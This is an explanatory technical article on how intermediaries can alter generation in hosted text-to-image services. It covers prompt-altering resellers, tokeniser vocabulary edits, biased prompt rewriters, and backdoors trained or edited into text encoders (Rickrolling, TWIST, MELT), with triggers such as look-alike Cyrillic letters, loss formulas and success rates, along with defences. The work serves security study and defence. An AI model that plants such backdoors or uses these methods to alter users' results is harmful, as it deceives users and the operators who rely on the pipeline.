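# Security of the text-encoding stage in hosted text-to-image services: where an intermediary can alter generation

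## How a hosted service turns a prompt into an image, and who can interfere

A user of a text-to-image service types a description, called a prompt, into a web page or an app and gets a picture back some seconds later. In a hosted service, the models run on a company's servers and not on the user's own machine. OpenAI, in *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), counted 4 billion pictures a week from its own tools alone.

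Services that run openly published models such as Stable Diffusion or FLUX generate images in two stages. A text encoder converts the prompt into a table of numbers, and a separate image generator produces the image from that table alone. Anyone who alters the table or the encoder therefore alters the image, while the prompt on the user's screen stays unchanged. The operator is the company or person running the service. An intermediary is any person, program or machine that can read or change a request after the user submits it and before the image is returned.

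### From the prompt to a table of numbers

A request enters through a web front end or an API, the interface other software uses to call the service. *ServerlessT2I* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a cloud platform in which a control program looks up which models the request needs, sends each model's job to a graphics processor (GPU) once its inputs are ready, and returns the output to the user. Customers of such platforms share one pool of GPUs and often upload their own combinations of models. Alibaba's records show 31,133 distinct combinations in 20 days.

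The text that reaches the encoder may differ from what the user typed, even if no one tampers with it. Some services have a language model expand a short prompt into a longer one. Hugging Face's *Flux2* documentation, which covers software for running Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2 models, lists this as an option called caption upsampling. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" that adds reasoning and live web search between a basic prompt and the final image.

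A tokeniser then splits the text into tokens, which are common words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. In early versions of Stable Diffusion, the output always has 77 positions. Two hold the start and end markers, and padding fills any that the prompt leaves empty. If the prompt is too long, the tokeniser discards the end of it. Because the tokeniser works on character codes, a Cyrillic "о" and a Latin "o" produce different tokens even though they look the same to a reader.

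The text encoder turns the token numbers into vectors, one list of numbers for each position, which together form a table called the prompt embedding. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the table has 77 rows of 1,024 numbers, or 78,848 numbers in total, and takes up about 158 kB at two bytes per number. The encoder mixes information from the surrounding text into each row, so "bat" after "baseball" gets a different vector from "bat" after "vampire". Nobody can read the prompt from the table or spot a changed row by eye.

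Text encoders have grown since Stable Diffusion 1.5, which uses only the text half of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. *Tuning Just Enough* (Chen, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) lists the encoders in later models: two CLIP variants in SDXL, three encoders in Stable Diffusion 3 (two CLIP variants and the much larger T5-XXL), two in the first FLUX and four in HiDream-I1. FLUX.2 went back to one encoder, but it is a general-purpose language model, Mistral Small 3.1. According to Hugging Face, the FLUX.2 software accepts up to 512 tokens and builds the embedding from layers 10, 20 and 30 of the language model. The smaller FLUX.2 Klein models use a Qwen3 language model and layers 9, 18 and 27.

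The choice of layers is a software setting separate from the encoder file, so an operator who verifies only the file would miss a change to that setting, even though it changes every embedding. Developers usually keep the encoder itself frozen while they train the image generator, so it remains a self-contained part that anyone can replace with another of the same shape. Chen and colleagues point out that people customarily treat encoders as plug-and-play modules. Stable Diffusion 3 uses three encoders, so its operator has three to verify.

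### From the table to the picture

The image generator is a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an image in small steps. Truong, Dang and Le (2024), in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, explain the principle through the training. The trainer takes a picture x₀ and mixes in random noise ε, by an amount that depends on the step t:

x_t = √a_t · x₀ + √(1 − a_t) · ε

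a_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t grows, so the last step holds only noise. The network learns to predict ε from x_t. Generation reverses this process. The service starts with pure noise, and at each step the network predicts the noise and the software removes a portion of it. Early diffusion models needed about 1,000 steps. FLUX.2, which uses a related rule called flow matching, takes 50 by default, and one of its faster variants takes 4. To save computation, the steps operate on a compressed form of the picture, called the latent, instead of on pixels.

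The prompt embedding enters through a calculation named cross-attention. For each region of the unfinished picture the network computes a query vector, and for each row of the prompt embedding it computes a key vector and a value vector. With these stacked into tables Q, K and V, and with d as the length of a key, the calculation is

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

The product QKᵀ scores how well each region matches each token position. Softmax turns each region's scores into weights that add up to one, and the region receives the weighted mix of the values. Suppose the prompt is "a dog on the bench" and the region where an animal is forming puts 70% of its weight on the row for "dog". If someone replaces that row with one that encodes a bird, 70% of the mix the region receives describes a bird. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.2 process text and image positions in a joint attention calculation, but they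 depend on the embedding just as much.

Two features of the process make the embedding a powerful place to intervene. The network consults the embedding at every step, so a single alteration acts 50 times in a 50-step run. Many services also use classifier-free guidance. As Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LegoDiffusion*, describe it, the network makes two predictions at each step, one with the prompt and one without. The software then exaggerates the difference between them:

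ε_final = ε_without + w · (ε_with − ε_without)

Hugging Face lists 4 as the default value of w for FLUX.2 Klein and uses an empty text for the prediction made without the prompt. Any shift that a tampered embedding causes in the prompted prediction is therefore multiplied by four. An intermediary could also tamper with the embedding of the empty text, since every guided generation subtracts the prediction made from it.

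After the last step, a decoder (the output half of a network called a variational autoencoder) expands the latent into pixels. The service may also use adapters, small add-on models that steer the result. Yang and colleagues distinguish two kinds. Some run beside the image generator and feed it extra signals at each step, such as ControlNet, which can impose the outlines of a reference picture. Others, such as LoRA, change the generator's own weights beforehand. Production systems often fetch LoRA files from remote storage on demand. Some systems start generating before the file arrives, pause when it does to patch the model in GPU memory, and then resume, so the weights can change partway through a picture.

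Safety checks run before and after these steps. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes an unusually full sequence of them. A language model screens the request before it reaches the image system, and a monitoring model examines all text and image inputs, then the finished picture before the user sees it. On prompts OpenAI designed to provoke forbidden pictures, 1.09% of attempts with one version of the model produced such a picture and got it past the filters. These checks look for violations of content policy. The card describes no check that the picture shows what the user asked for, and showing one brand of soft drink in place of another doesn't violate content policy.

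OpenAI adds two things to the images it delivers: metadata in the C2PA format, an industry standard for recording a file's origin, and SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind. These help establish that an image came from OpenAI's service, but they would not reveal interference inside the service, because an image generated from an altered embedding still comes from that service.

### Systems without a separate encoder

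Some of the most widely used services no longer fit this description. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) presents image generation as a native ability of GPT-4o, a single multimodal model that handles both text and images. It generates images autoregressively, producing each piece based on the pieces before it, much as a language model produces words. OpenAI's earlier image models, DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3, were diffusion models. According to Neurohive's *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, OpenAI's research lead would not say whether the April 2026 model uses diffusion or autoregression, and the system card for Images 2.5 does not discuss the architecture.

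Outsiders cannot identify a text encoder in a single multimodal model, which may pass no embedding between components. An attacker would need access to the running model to change its internal vectors. The prompt, the rewriting step, the model file as a whole, the filters and the delivery of the image remain exposed. Attacks on a separate encoder apply to the other family of systems, which is still widely used. Jiang and colleagues report that text-to-image work took 28% of all GPU use on their cloud platform in March 2026, more than any other GPU workload. The popular models they tested there, including FLUX, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and SDXL, all have separate encoders.

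### Where an attacker can stand

Many people reach an image model through a reseller's app or a prompt tool, which forwards their prompts to the operator's API. Such an app reads every prompt and every returned picture and can change either. Encrypting the connection does not prevent this, since the app is one of its endpoints. The operator receives a well-formed request and cannot tell what the user originally typed. Chen and colleagues add that people copy prompts from untrusted sources, and that prompt-improvement tools can insert rare characters that remain in the final text. A reseller ordinarily cannot change the embedding directly unless the operator's API accepts embeddings in place of text.

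The supplier of a model file never sees a request. It can act only before the service opens, through the encoder, image generator or adapter that the operator downloads. Truong and colleagues note that open platforms for sharing models make it easier to spread manipulated ones. Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who can retrain one or more text encoders but has no access to the rest of the pipeline. The attacker plants a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a chosen trigger. Once the service is running, the attacker can no longer change any model but can still insert the trigger into a prompt. A supplier who cannot alter prompts needs someone else to insert the trigger, so a supplier and a prompt tool working together are more dangerous than either alone.

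Another customer of the same platform starts with no right to read or change anyone else's requests, but does share infrastructure with other customers. On Jiang and colleagues' platform, customers supply their own model code, which runs on GPUs that also serve other customers. Operators also save money by sharing loaded models between customers, and sometimes by reusing half-finished generations. To attack from this position, a customer needs either a failure of isolation or a shared store whose contents affect other customers' images.

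What an intruder on the operator's internal network can do depends on how the service is laid out. If the encoder and the image generator run in one process, the embedding never leaves that machine's memory, and the intruder has to take over the machine. If they run as separate processes or on separate machines, the embedding travels between them, and an intruder on that path may be able to read or replace it. Deserialisation on the receiving side, which rebuilds a program object from the received bytes, is a further risk because with unsafe formats it can run code that the sender has hidden in those bytes. An intruder who does this controls the receiving process and no longer needs to intercept individual embeddings.

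An engineer with permission to deploy software can alter generation without breaking in. They can replace a model file or add a few lines of code between two components, and the change may pass for routine maintenance. Ordinary pipeline software already includes features that make such changes possible. Hugging Face documents an input for ready-made embeddings, which the pipeline uses instead of encoding a prompt. It also documents a hook that runs the operator's own code after each denoising step, with access to the latent. Developers use both for legitimate purposes, such as giving one word more weight, but nothing in the design ties an embedding to the prompt it is supposed to represent.

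The operator can read and change everything. It also has honest reasons to intervene, such as rewriting prompts and filtering unsafe content, which both alter what the user would otherwise get. Whether an intervention counts as manipulation depends on what the operator has told its users, who have little means of checking whether it does what it says. An operator's controls on its own encoder can catch other attackers but not the operator, so a user who distrusts the operator needs evidence that the operator cannot forge.

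All these cases differ from the better-known one in which a user words a prompt cleverly to get a forbidden picture past the filters. That user knows what they typed and wants the unusual result. Truong and colleagues class such attempts as adversarial attacks, which use crafted inputs on an unmodified model, and distinguish them from backdoors, which require a modified one. An intermediary may use the same wording tricks to deceive the user instead of the operator, and a filter that looks only for forbidden content may find nothing to block.

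The table follows a request in order and gives the least access that an attacker needs at each component.

| Component | Access needed | Effect on the image |
|---|---|---|
| Web front end, API or reseller's app | Control of the software that forwards the prompt | Any content that a prompt can describe |
| Prompt rewriter | Control of the rewriting model or its instructions | Added, missing or different subjects and styles |
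| Tokeniser | Write access to the vocabulary file or tokeniser code | A picture of different words from those in the prompt |
| Text encoder | Supply or replacement of the encoder file, or of its settings | Normal pictures until a trigger appears, or a bias in all of them |
| Prompt embedding | Write access to memory or to the link between encoder and generator | A different subject, style or detail, with prompt and model files intact |
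| Image generator and adapters | Supply or replacement of weights or adapter files | Hidden behaviour or a persistent change of style or content |
| Starting noise and latent | Write access to the running process or to a store of unfinished generations | Changed layout, or content left over from another generation |
| Decoder | Supply or replacement of the decoder file | Changed colours, textures or marks, up to a different picture |
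| Safety filter | Control of the filter or its settings | Delivery of forbidden pictures, or refusal of harmless ones |
| Delivery | Control of storage, or of an app that relays the picture | Replacement or editing of the finished picture |

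## Changing the prompt before it is encoded

An intermediary can change a prompt without knowing how image models work, because the prompt is ordinary text until the text encoder runs. The encoder and image generator then process the altered prompt normally. Before encoding, the prompt passes through software in the user's browser, often through a reseller or router, then through the operator's prompt rewriter, and finally through the tokeniser.

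### Browser tools, resellers and routers

A browser extension with permission to read and change web pages can read the prompt as the user types it, and so can any script that the page loads from another company. Either can alter the request as it leaves the browser while the text box still shows the original words. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) describes a related case in which a shop's website loads a chatbot through an outside supplier's script. An attacker who compromises that script gains the chatbot's access to the logged-in customer's details and conversation history.

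Resellers, and routers that forward requests to several model providers, see the prompt one step later. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou et al., 2026) reports that no provider enforces a cryptographic check that a request arrives as the client sent it. The reseller also chooses what text its app shows the user.

Three studies from 2026 measured how such intermediaries behave, but only with language models. Liu and colleagues tested 28 paid routers and 400 free ones and found that nine injected malicious code. Two routers used triggers meant to evade detection, and 17 touched decoy cloud credentials planted by the researchers. These routers served AI agents, which can run commands and hold passwords. Image prompts contain much less worth stealing, so the rate may not apply to text-to-image services.

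In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for substituted models in "shadow APIs", resellers that offer well-known models without documenting where they get them. They found 17 of these services used across 187 academic papers and tested three in depth. Of 24 model endpoints, 11 failed a fingerprint check, which compares a model's characteristic answers with those of known models. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through the official API and about 37% through the resellers.

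*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring altered prompts. The team sent identical requests to 20 resellers and to the official APIs, then compared the input token counts each reported. Five resellers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more tokens than the official API. For one question, the official API reported 36 tokens and three resellers reported about 4,417. Nearly all the extra tokens were cached, meaning the provider had already processed that text for an earlier request. A reseller could produce this pattern by adding its own standing instructions before every question or by misreporting its counts. The team also screened 3,332 replies to harmless coding requests and found no confirmed cases of injected content.

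Partial substitution is hard to detect from outside. Wu and colleagues simulated a reseller that answered a quarter of GPT-6 Astra requests with GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper related model. Their accuracy test flagged the substitution in only 4% of runs. When the reseller answered half of the requests with Luna, the test flagged it in 78% of runs.

For image models, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Claimed Text-to-Image Models via Boundary-Aware Prompt Optimization*, designed a test that a customer could run against a reseller. The model's owner takes an ordinary prompt and searches for an eight-token ending that moves its embedding close to the border between two subjects. The claimed model then draws sometimes one subject and sometimes another. Other models usually stay with one, because their borders lie elsewhere. The customer generates ten pictures, and a vision model counts the share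 r that no longer show the original subject. The score is

C = |2r − 1|

which is 0 for an even split and 1 when all ten pictures agree. The reseller passes if its score is no higher than the owner's. Across five open models, the method reached an average accuracy of 96%, against 60% for the only earlier method.

Zhao and colleagues ran this test in the laboratory, not on any commercial reseller. The test also requires the prompt to reach the model unchanged, so a reseller that ran the right model but tidied up prompts might strip the odd ending and fail the test. A dishonest reseller could learn to recognise such endings and send only those requests to the genuine model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists this kind of evasion among the ways a language-model provider could hide a substitution.

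### Rewriting by the service itself

Operators have good reason to rewrite prompts, because more detailed prompts tend to produce better images. *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Input-Side Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that a trained rewriter improved image quality, aesthetics and the match between image and text across several image models. Black Forest Labs recommends the practice, which it calls prompt upsampling, in the README for *FLUX.2*. The software can use the same language model that encodes the text, or any model available through OpenRouter, a commercial router. With OpenRouter, the prompt leaves the operator's machines, and both the router and the chosen model can change it before it is encoded.

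Users may or may not see the longer prompt. FLUX.2 is software for others to run, so each operator decides what to display. In OpenAI's image generation tool, the main language model revises the prompt automatically, and the API returns the new version in a field called revised_prompt. OpenAI's *Images*, the reference for direct calls to its image models, lists this field as optional. So does *Images* from DigitalOcean, a cloud company that offers GPT-Image-1 to its customers. The field goes to the app's developer, who may never show it to anyone, and it arrives with the finished picture. A reseller that edited the prompt can edit this field just as easily when it relays the response.

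Users expect a prompt rewriter to change their words, so a corrupted one attracts less suspicion. Kou, Pei and colleagues (2024) demonstrated an attack named RAt, which replaces words during refinement to bias the images towards a group the attacker has chosen. The optimisation that selects the words also penalises any that would reveal the bias. The images still improve in quality, so users have a reason to keep the tool. Showing users the revised prompt helps less against this attack than against a crude insertion, because the wording is chosen to look innocent.

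### How little text is enough

Zhuang, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion*, showed how small a change can be. They added a single "word" of at most five characters to prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4. They called the attack query-free because the search for those characters never runs the image generator. It needs only the CLIP text encoder, which anyone can download. If τ(x) is the embedding of the original prompt and τ(x′) that of the altered one, the search looks for the x′ that minimises

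cos(τ(x), τ(x′))

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and falls as the angle between them grows. An earlier attack needed 10,000 queries to the image model for each prompt.

Zhuang and colleagues tested 20 prompts with ten pictures each and rated the pictures by CLIP score, an automatic measure of how well a picture matches a text. The average was 0.277 for unchanged prompts and 0.271 with five random characters added. The best of three search methods, a genetic algorithm that mutates candidate strings and keeps the most effective, lowered it to 0.203. For a prompt about a black bicycle against a brick wall, the string it found contained an "E", and the pictures seemed to show the film robot WALL-E. The researchers therefore tried adding "E" or "WALLE" by hand. This barely changed the score from 0.293, whereas the algorithm's string had lowered it to 0.217, so a readable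 hint could not account for the effect.

A targeted version removes one subject and leaves the rest. To erase "a young man", for instance, the attacker writes ten sentences that end with the phrase and the same ten without it, encodes both sets and subtracts one from the other. The attack then minimises the similarity only over the positions in the embedding where the difference has the same sign in all ten pairs. The score for the targeted subject fell from 0.229 to 0.186.

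These scores measure how far the pictures drifted from the prompt, not whether five characters can add a new subject the attacker chose. The experiment covered one early model with one small encoder and did not test the language-model encoders of systems such as FLUX.2. An intermediary that controls the whole prompt can simply write what it wants in plain words. The five-character attack matters more where the user might see the final text, because a short meaningless string looks like a typing error or a stray reference code.

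### The tokeniser files

Users don't usually see the token numbers that the encoder receives. NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity* explains how an attacker can change these numbers in language models by editing the tokeniser's vocabulary, an easily edited plain text file. In NVIDIA's example, the attacker gives "deny" the number that belongs to "allow", so the model receives "deny all unauthorized users" as "allow all unauthorized users". If the same edit in an image service gave "cat" the number for "dog", every customer who asked for a cat would get a dog, even though the prompt and the encoder's weights were intact. Changing a rarer word would suit an attacker better because fewer people would complain.

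The attacker needs write access to the file, to the repository it comes from or to the local cache. Divyanshu (2026), in *Tokenizer Tampering*, published by the security company HiddenLayer, warns that people who download models do not usually verify this file. Security scans tend to look for malicious code, leaked secrets and altered weights instead. Further training does not rebuild the vocabulary, so a tampered file passes into every model derived from the original. Divyanshu's demonstrations alter the text that a language model writes. A text encoder does not write text, but a prompt rewriter does, and a tampered tokeniser there could add words to the revised prompt.

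*BAGM* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023) measured this kind of interference in image pipelines. Its "surface attack" adds a few lines of code after the tokeniser and leaves the vocabulary unchanged. When the code finds the token for "burger", "coffee" or "drink", it inserts the tokens for McDonald's, Starbucks or Coca-Cola, respectively, before, after or in place of it. The team took its prompts from a public collection of photo captions and used two models to assess the generated images.

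| Image pipeline | Classifier detected the brand | Caption named the brand |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 47% | 12% |
| Kandinsky | 70% | 20% |
| DeepFloyd-IF | 88% | 34% |

For Kandinsky and DeepFloyd-IF, the classifier's figures are about four times those for the unmodified pipelines. The classifier could choose only between the ordinary product, the brand and neither, which may have inflated its count. The captions are a stricter test, since a one-line description can omit a small logo on a cup. Prompts without a trigger word produced the same pictures as before because the attack changes no model. Vice and colleagues concede that an expert reading the code would easily find the addition, though it would be harder to notice deep inside a software kit.

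### Showing, logging and normalising the text

An operator can show the user the exact text that the encoder received by taking the token IDs at the encoder's input and decoding them with a separate, verified copy of the tokeniser. This would reveal a swapped vocabulary entry, and it would show "Starbucks" to a user who had asked only for coffee. A revised_prompt field is less reliable because it records the rewriter's output, and the tokeniser may then cut off the end or map a word to the wrong ID.

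Any reseller between the operator and the user could also alter the returned text. To guard against this, the operator could sign the text or show it on a page the reseller does not control. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) proposes a different remedy for language-model routers, in which only a hardware-protected part of the router handles the unencrypted request. The reseller's other software then cannot read the prompt in order to rewrite it.

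Logs help the operator find where a change happened. NVIDIA points out that a log of text alone can miss tokeniser tampering, so the log should hold the prompt as it arrived, the rewritten prompt and the token numbers. An investigator can then compare each stage with the next. Because the log begins when the request reaches the operator, the investigator also needs the user's copy of the original prompt to detect earlier changes by a browser extension or reseller.

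Unicode normalisation converts variant forms of a character into one standard form before the tokeniser runs. The stricter versions also turn full-width Latin letters into ordinary ones. This removes some differences that a reader would overlook, including some that an attacker could use as backdoor triggers or to make a filter and the generator process the same prompt differently. It does not turn a Cyrillic "о" into a Latin "o", because they are separate letters. To catch that swap, the operator needs a list of look-alike characters and a check for words that mix alphabets, and the check must not flag ordinary Russian prompts. Normalisation also does not affect the strings that Zhuang and colleagues found, which consist of ordinary keyboard characters, or plain English words added by a reseller.

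All three measures apply to the encoder's input. If someone replaces the prompt embedding after encoding, the returned text and the log are still accurate, but the image doesn't match them.

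## Text encoders that have been tampered with

A tampered text encoder produces the wrong embedding for the user's prompt. The prompt and the logged token IDs are still correct, and the image generator works as its developers intended.

### Why attackers choose the encoder

Training a text encoder from scratch can take weeks or months and needs millions of captioned pictures, so most developers download a finished one. *TWIST* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the three most popular text encoders on Civitai, a site where people share image models and add-ons, had 114,700, 64,000 and 18,200 downloads.

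*Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022) points out that a backdoor in a frozen encoder does not have to survive further training.

A single encoder is also used in many models. The one in Stable Diffusion 1.5 is part of SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, and it has uses outside image generation, such as image search. Struppek and his co-authors put an encoder with 32 backdoors into a search tool for LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images, without adapting either one. When a query contained a trigger, the tool returned pictures that matched the attacker's hidden description.

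### Training a backdoor into an encoder

Struppek and colleagues made Stable Diffusion produce pictures of the singer Rick Astley in response to a prompt for boats on a lake if one "o" in the prompt was Cyrillic. This resembles rickrolling, an internet prank that tricks people into watching an Astley music video.

The attacker starts with two copies of the clean encoder, a teacher that never changes and a student that becomes the tampered encoder. Apart from the encoder, the attacker needs only a collection of ordinary English captions. The method uses no pictures and requires neither the encoder's original training data nor knowledge of the victim's pipeline.

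Suppose the hidden target is "A photo of Rick Astley dancing". At each training step, the software takes some captions, replaces every Latin "o" with a Cyrillic one and has the student encode the result. The teacher encodes the hidden target. The backdoor loss measures how far apart the two embeddings are:

L_backdoor = average over captions v of d(E(y), Ẽ(v ⊕ t))

Here E is the teacher, Ẽ is the student, y is the hidden target and v ⊕ t is a caption with the trigger inserted. The distance d is negative cosine similarity, so a perfect match gives −1. Lowering this loss trains the student to encode any caption with the trigger as a request for Rick Astley.

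On its own, the backdoor loss could also damage the student's handling of ordinary prompts. A second term, the utility loss, prevents this. The teacher and the student both encode a separate batch of unchanged captions w, and the loss measures the distance between their results:

L_utility = average over captions w of d(E(w), Ẽ(w))

Training minimises the weighted sum

L = L_utility + β · L_backdoor

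with β set to 0.1. The student begins as an exact copy of the teacher, so its utility loss starts at the best possible value, −1. Training then pulls the triggered captions towards the target, and the utility loss penalises side effects on everything else. The lowest possible total is −1.1. A larger β favours the backdoor over normal behaviour, and Chen and colleagues later used 0.9 with the same two losses.

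Each step in the main experiments used 128 clean captions and 32 triggered ones per backdoor. With 64 triggered captions, 100 steps took about 100 seconds on one NVIDIA V100, a data-centre GPU released in 2017.

This version is a target-prompt backdoor, which replaces the user's request with a fixed description. A target-attribute backdoor changes one aspect of the picture and keeps the rest. To train one, the attacker replaces a single letter in each caption with a trigger character, such as a Cyrillic "а". The teacher encodes the same caption with the word containing that letter replaced by an attribute such as "black and white photo". The student learns to encode any word containing the trigger as that phrase. Adding an extra word with a Cyrillic "а" to a prompt then turns the picture black and white without changing its subject.

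Look-alike letters are useful triggers for an attacker who can edit prompts but wants to avoid the user's notice. Struppek and colleagues list 17 possible substitutes for "o", from the Greek omicron, which looks identical, to visibly accented letters such as "ô". Emojis, acronyms, names and ordinary words also work as triggers. An unexpected image from a prompt containing a Cyrillic letter does not prove tampering, because the same group had earlier found that single non-Latin characters can bias the output of unmodified models.

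The same training can also be used for protection. If the trigger is a word associated with nudity and the target is an empty string, the encoder stops passing on that word's meaning. Struppek and colleagues used this to suppress explicit pictures, though they warn that phrases such as "taking a shower" may still produce them. An operator may therefore have a good reason to run a modified encoder.

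### How well the backdoors work

The team tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 but reported no attack success rate because, they said, a single percentage could not describe the behaviour well. In most of their examples, one trigger character replaced the whole picture. In some, they had to swap several letters to remove the original prompt's influence completely.

They also generated pictures from 100 captions, each containing one trigger, and used an untampered CLIP model to compare the pictures with the hidden target. Unmodified Stable Diffusion scores 0.303 when given the target prompt directly. The triggers still reliably produced the targeted content when one encoder held 32 backdoors.

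Two later teams repeated the attack and did measure success rates. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Li and colleagues found an average success rate of 90% across four object swaps, such as a dog for a cat. Chen and colleagues replaced the whole picture, with success rates of 98% on the same model and 90% on SDXL. In Li's tests the attack failed completely on Stable Diffusion 2.1, so the original settings apparently don't suit every encoder.

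The tampered encoders showed almost no sign of their backdoors on ordinary prompts. Researchers commonly measure image quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real photographs, and lower scores are better. The clean model scored 17.05, and adding more target-prompt backdoors slightly improved the score. Struppek and colleagues also paired the tampered encoders with CLIP's image encoder and had them classify photographs. The clean pair classified 69.82% correctly, and the tampered ones did only slightly worse, even with many backdoors. An operator who tested a tampered encoder on everyday prompts or a standard benchmark would probably approve it.

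Some attacks only partly worked. With target-prompt backdoors, elements of the user's prompt sometimes still appeared in the image, particularly when the trigger was in an added keyword. Attribute backdoors did not reliably change the appearance of celebrities.

### Editing the weights directly

TWIST (Li et al., 2025) plants a backdoor without any training captions. Earlier research on language models found that certain middle layers work rather like a lookup table, where an input pattern retrieves an associated output pattern. TWIST builds on this finding by adding an entry to the table.

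Suppose W is the weight matrix of the chosen layer and x is the vector that arrives there. The attacker adds the product of two vectors, u and v, to the matrix:

W′ = W + uvᵀ

The layer's output then becomes

W′x = Wx + ⟨v, x⟩ · u

The number ⟨v, x⟩ measures how strongly x matches v. The attacker chooses v so that this number is large for the trigger and close to zero for other words. The vector u moves the embedding towards the target, in proportion to ⟨v, x⟩. If ⟨v, x⟩ were 1 for "dog" and 0.01 for "tree", the embedding of "dog" would move by u and that of "tree" by a hundredth of u.

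To find these vectors, the attacker puts the trigger into a set of template sentences and averages the layer's inputs. An optimiser then adjusts the push for up to 100 rounds, until the sentences about a dog produce the embedding that a clean encoder gives for "cat". A penalty keeps the push small so that other prompts change as little as possible. Li and colleagues tried layers 3 to 11 of the CLIP encoder and got the best results from layer 7. Edits near the encoder's input or output worked much less well.

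TWIST and the 2022 method were compared on Stable Diffusion 1.5. For each object swap, 500 pictures were generated from 50 sentence templates, and an image classifier checked whether each picture showed the target.

| | Rickrolling | TWIST |
|---|---|---|
| Average attack success rate | 90.35% | 91.00% |
| Training texts needed | 635,561 | 0 |
| Weights changed | 123 million | 2.36 million |
| Time | 53 seconds | 25 seconds |
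| Rise in FID on clean prompts (from 23.80) | 1.03 | 0.37 |

The paper's headline improvement of 78 percentage points is over EvilEdit, a 2024 attack on the image generator. TWIST succeeds about as often as Rickrolling but needs less data and changes far fewer weights. Its reported success rates vary between tests. For the dog-to-cat swap on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the rate is 93% in one comparison and 100% in another.

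Most of the TWIST triggers are everyday words that customers type themselves, so the supplier doesn't need anyone else to insert them. Li and colleagues show sample pictures in which "a cola" produces Pepsi, "a pair of shoes" produces Nikes and "a religious symbol" produces a Christian cross. Each picture fits its prompt, so a customer has little reason to suspect anything. Li and colleagues also made "beautiful" produce nude figures, which users would notice at once. An attacker could instead choose a rare trigger such as "ô", which worked in 95.4% of cases.

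A service may add a LoRA adapter to a tampered model. To test whether this removes the backdoor, Li and colleagues applied ten adapters from Civitai to a model that had been tampered with to draw cats in place of dogs. With the five adapters unrelated to dogs, the attack succeeded 88% of the time on average. With the five made for drawing dogs, the average was 64%; one stopped the attack completely, but another left it at 97%. An adapter might therefore disable a backdoor by accident, but operators cannot rely on this.

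### Models with several encoders

When a model combines the outputs of several encoders, a clean encoder still represents what the user asked for even if another encoder's output is false. Chen and colleagues measured how much this helps in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which uses CLIP-L, CLIP-G and T5-XXL. They used the 2022 method to train a backdoor into each encoder separately, and generated pictures with all seven combinations that included at least one tampered encoder.

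The trigger was again a Cyrillic "о", and the team tried four kinds of target. The first replaced the whole picture, for example with a white teapot. The second replaced a dog with another object, such as a bird or a banana. The third imposed a style, such as pixel art. The fourth changed an action, so that a person meant to be pointing at an animal was touching or kissing it.

An attacker had to tamper with all three encoders to replace the whole picture reliably. The attack succeeded 70% of the time with only the two CLIP encoders tampered with, and 98% of the time with T5-XXL as well. Tampering with CLIP-G alone was enough to change the object. Changing the style or the action required both CLIP encoders, and adding T5-XXL brought no gain. For three of the four targets, an attacker can therefore ignore T5-XXL, which holds about 85% of the encoder weights.

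Chen and colleagues then used LoRA to reduce the number of values the attacker has to train, and called the resulting attack MELT. LoRA can modify a text encoder just as it modifies an image generator. It leaves the original weights frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix it adapts. For a 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix, using thin matrices of 1,000 by 4 and 4 by 1,000 reduces the number of values to train from a million to 8,000.

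| Target | Encoders changed | Success, all their weights retrained | Success with MELT | MELT's weights as a share of all encoder weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | All three | 97.8% | 99% | 0.20% |
| One object | CLIP-G | 100% | 99% | 0.11% |
| Style | CLIP-L and CLIP-G | 99.6% | 100% | 0.14% |
| Action | CLIP-L and CLIP-G | 76% | 77% | 0.14% |

MELT barely changed image quality on clean prompts. The FID was between 24.29 and 25.01, compared with 24.46 for the untampered model. Differences of a point or two in the success rates mean little, because the tests of whole pictures and styles used only 50 captions. The success rates also depend on automatic judging. For whole pictures and actions, a vision model answered a yes-or-no question about each image. The lower rate for actions may reflect the image generator as much as the encoders, since the generator helps determine how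 figures are arranged in a scene.

Using several encoders thus gives some protection against a single bad file when the attacker wants to replace everything, but none against an object swap through CLIP-G. The encoder that matters also differs between models. In FLUX.1, which combines a CLIP encoder with T5, Li and colleagues tampered with T5 alone and turned dogs into cats 95% of the time. The quality of clean pictures fell more than in their Stable Diffusion tests, with the FID rising from 29.48 to 32.75.

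The protection also depends on where the files come from. If an operator downloads all three encoders in one package, its supplier can tamper with all of them. FLUX.2 has only one encoder, so there would be no clean ones to offset the tampering. None of the three studies tested a general-purpose language model like the one FLUX.2 uses. Edits to FLUX.2's encoder after layer 30 would not affect the picture, because the software uses nothing from later layers.

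### How a tampered encoder reaches a service

The attacker has to get someone to load the tampered encoder. Struppek and colleagues describe the simplest way, which is to download a well-known encoder, add a backdoor and publish the result under a name or web address that closely resembles the original. Many people set up models by copying commands from online tutorials and public code, so one wrong address in a popular tutorial could spread a tampered encoder widely.

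An attacker can also offer an encoder without imitating another publisher, by claiming that it produces better pictures. The Civitai download counts show that people install encoders from such sites. MELT makes this easier, because a LoRA file that changes a text encoder looks like any other add-on. An operator can avoid a look-alike by downloading a specific version from the original publisher and checking its signature or checksum, if the publisher provides one.

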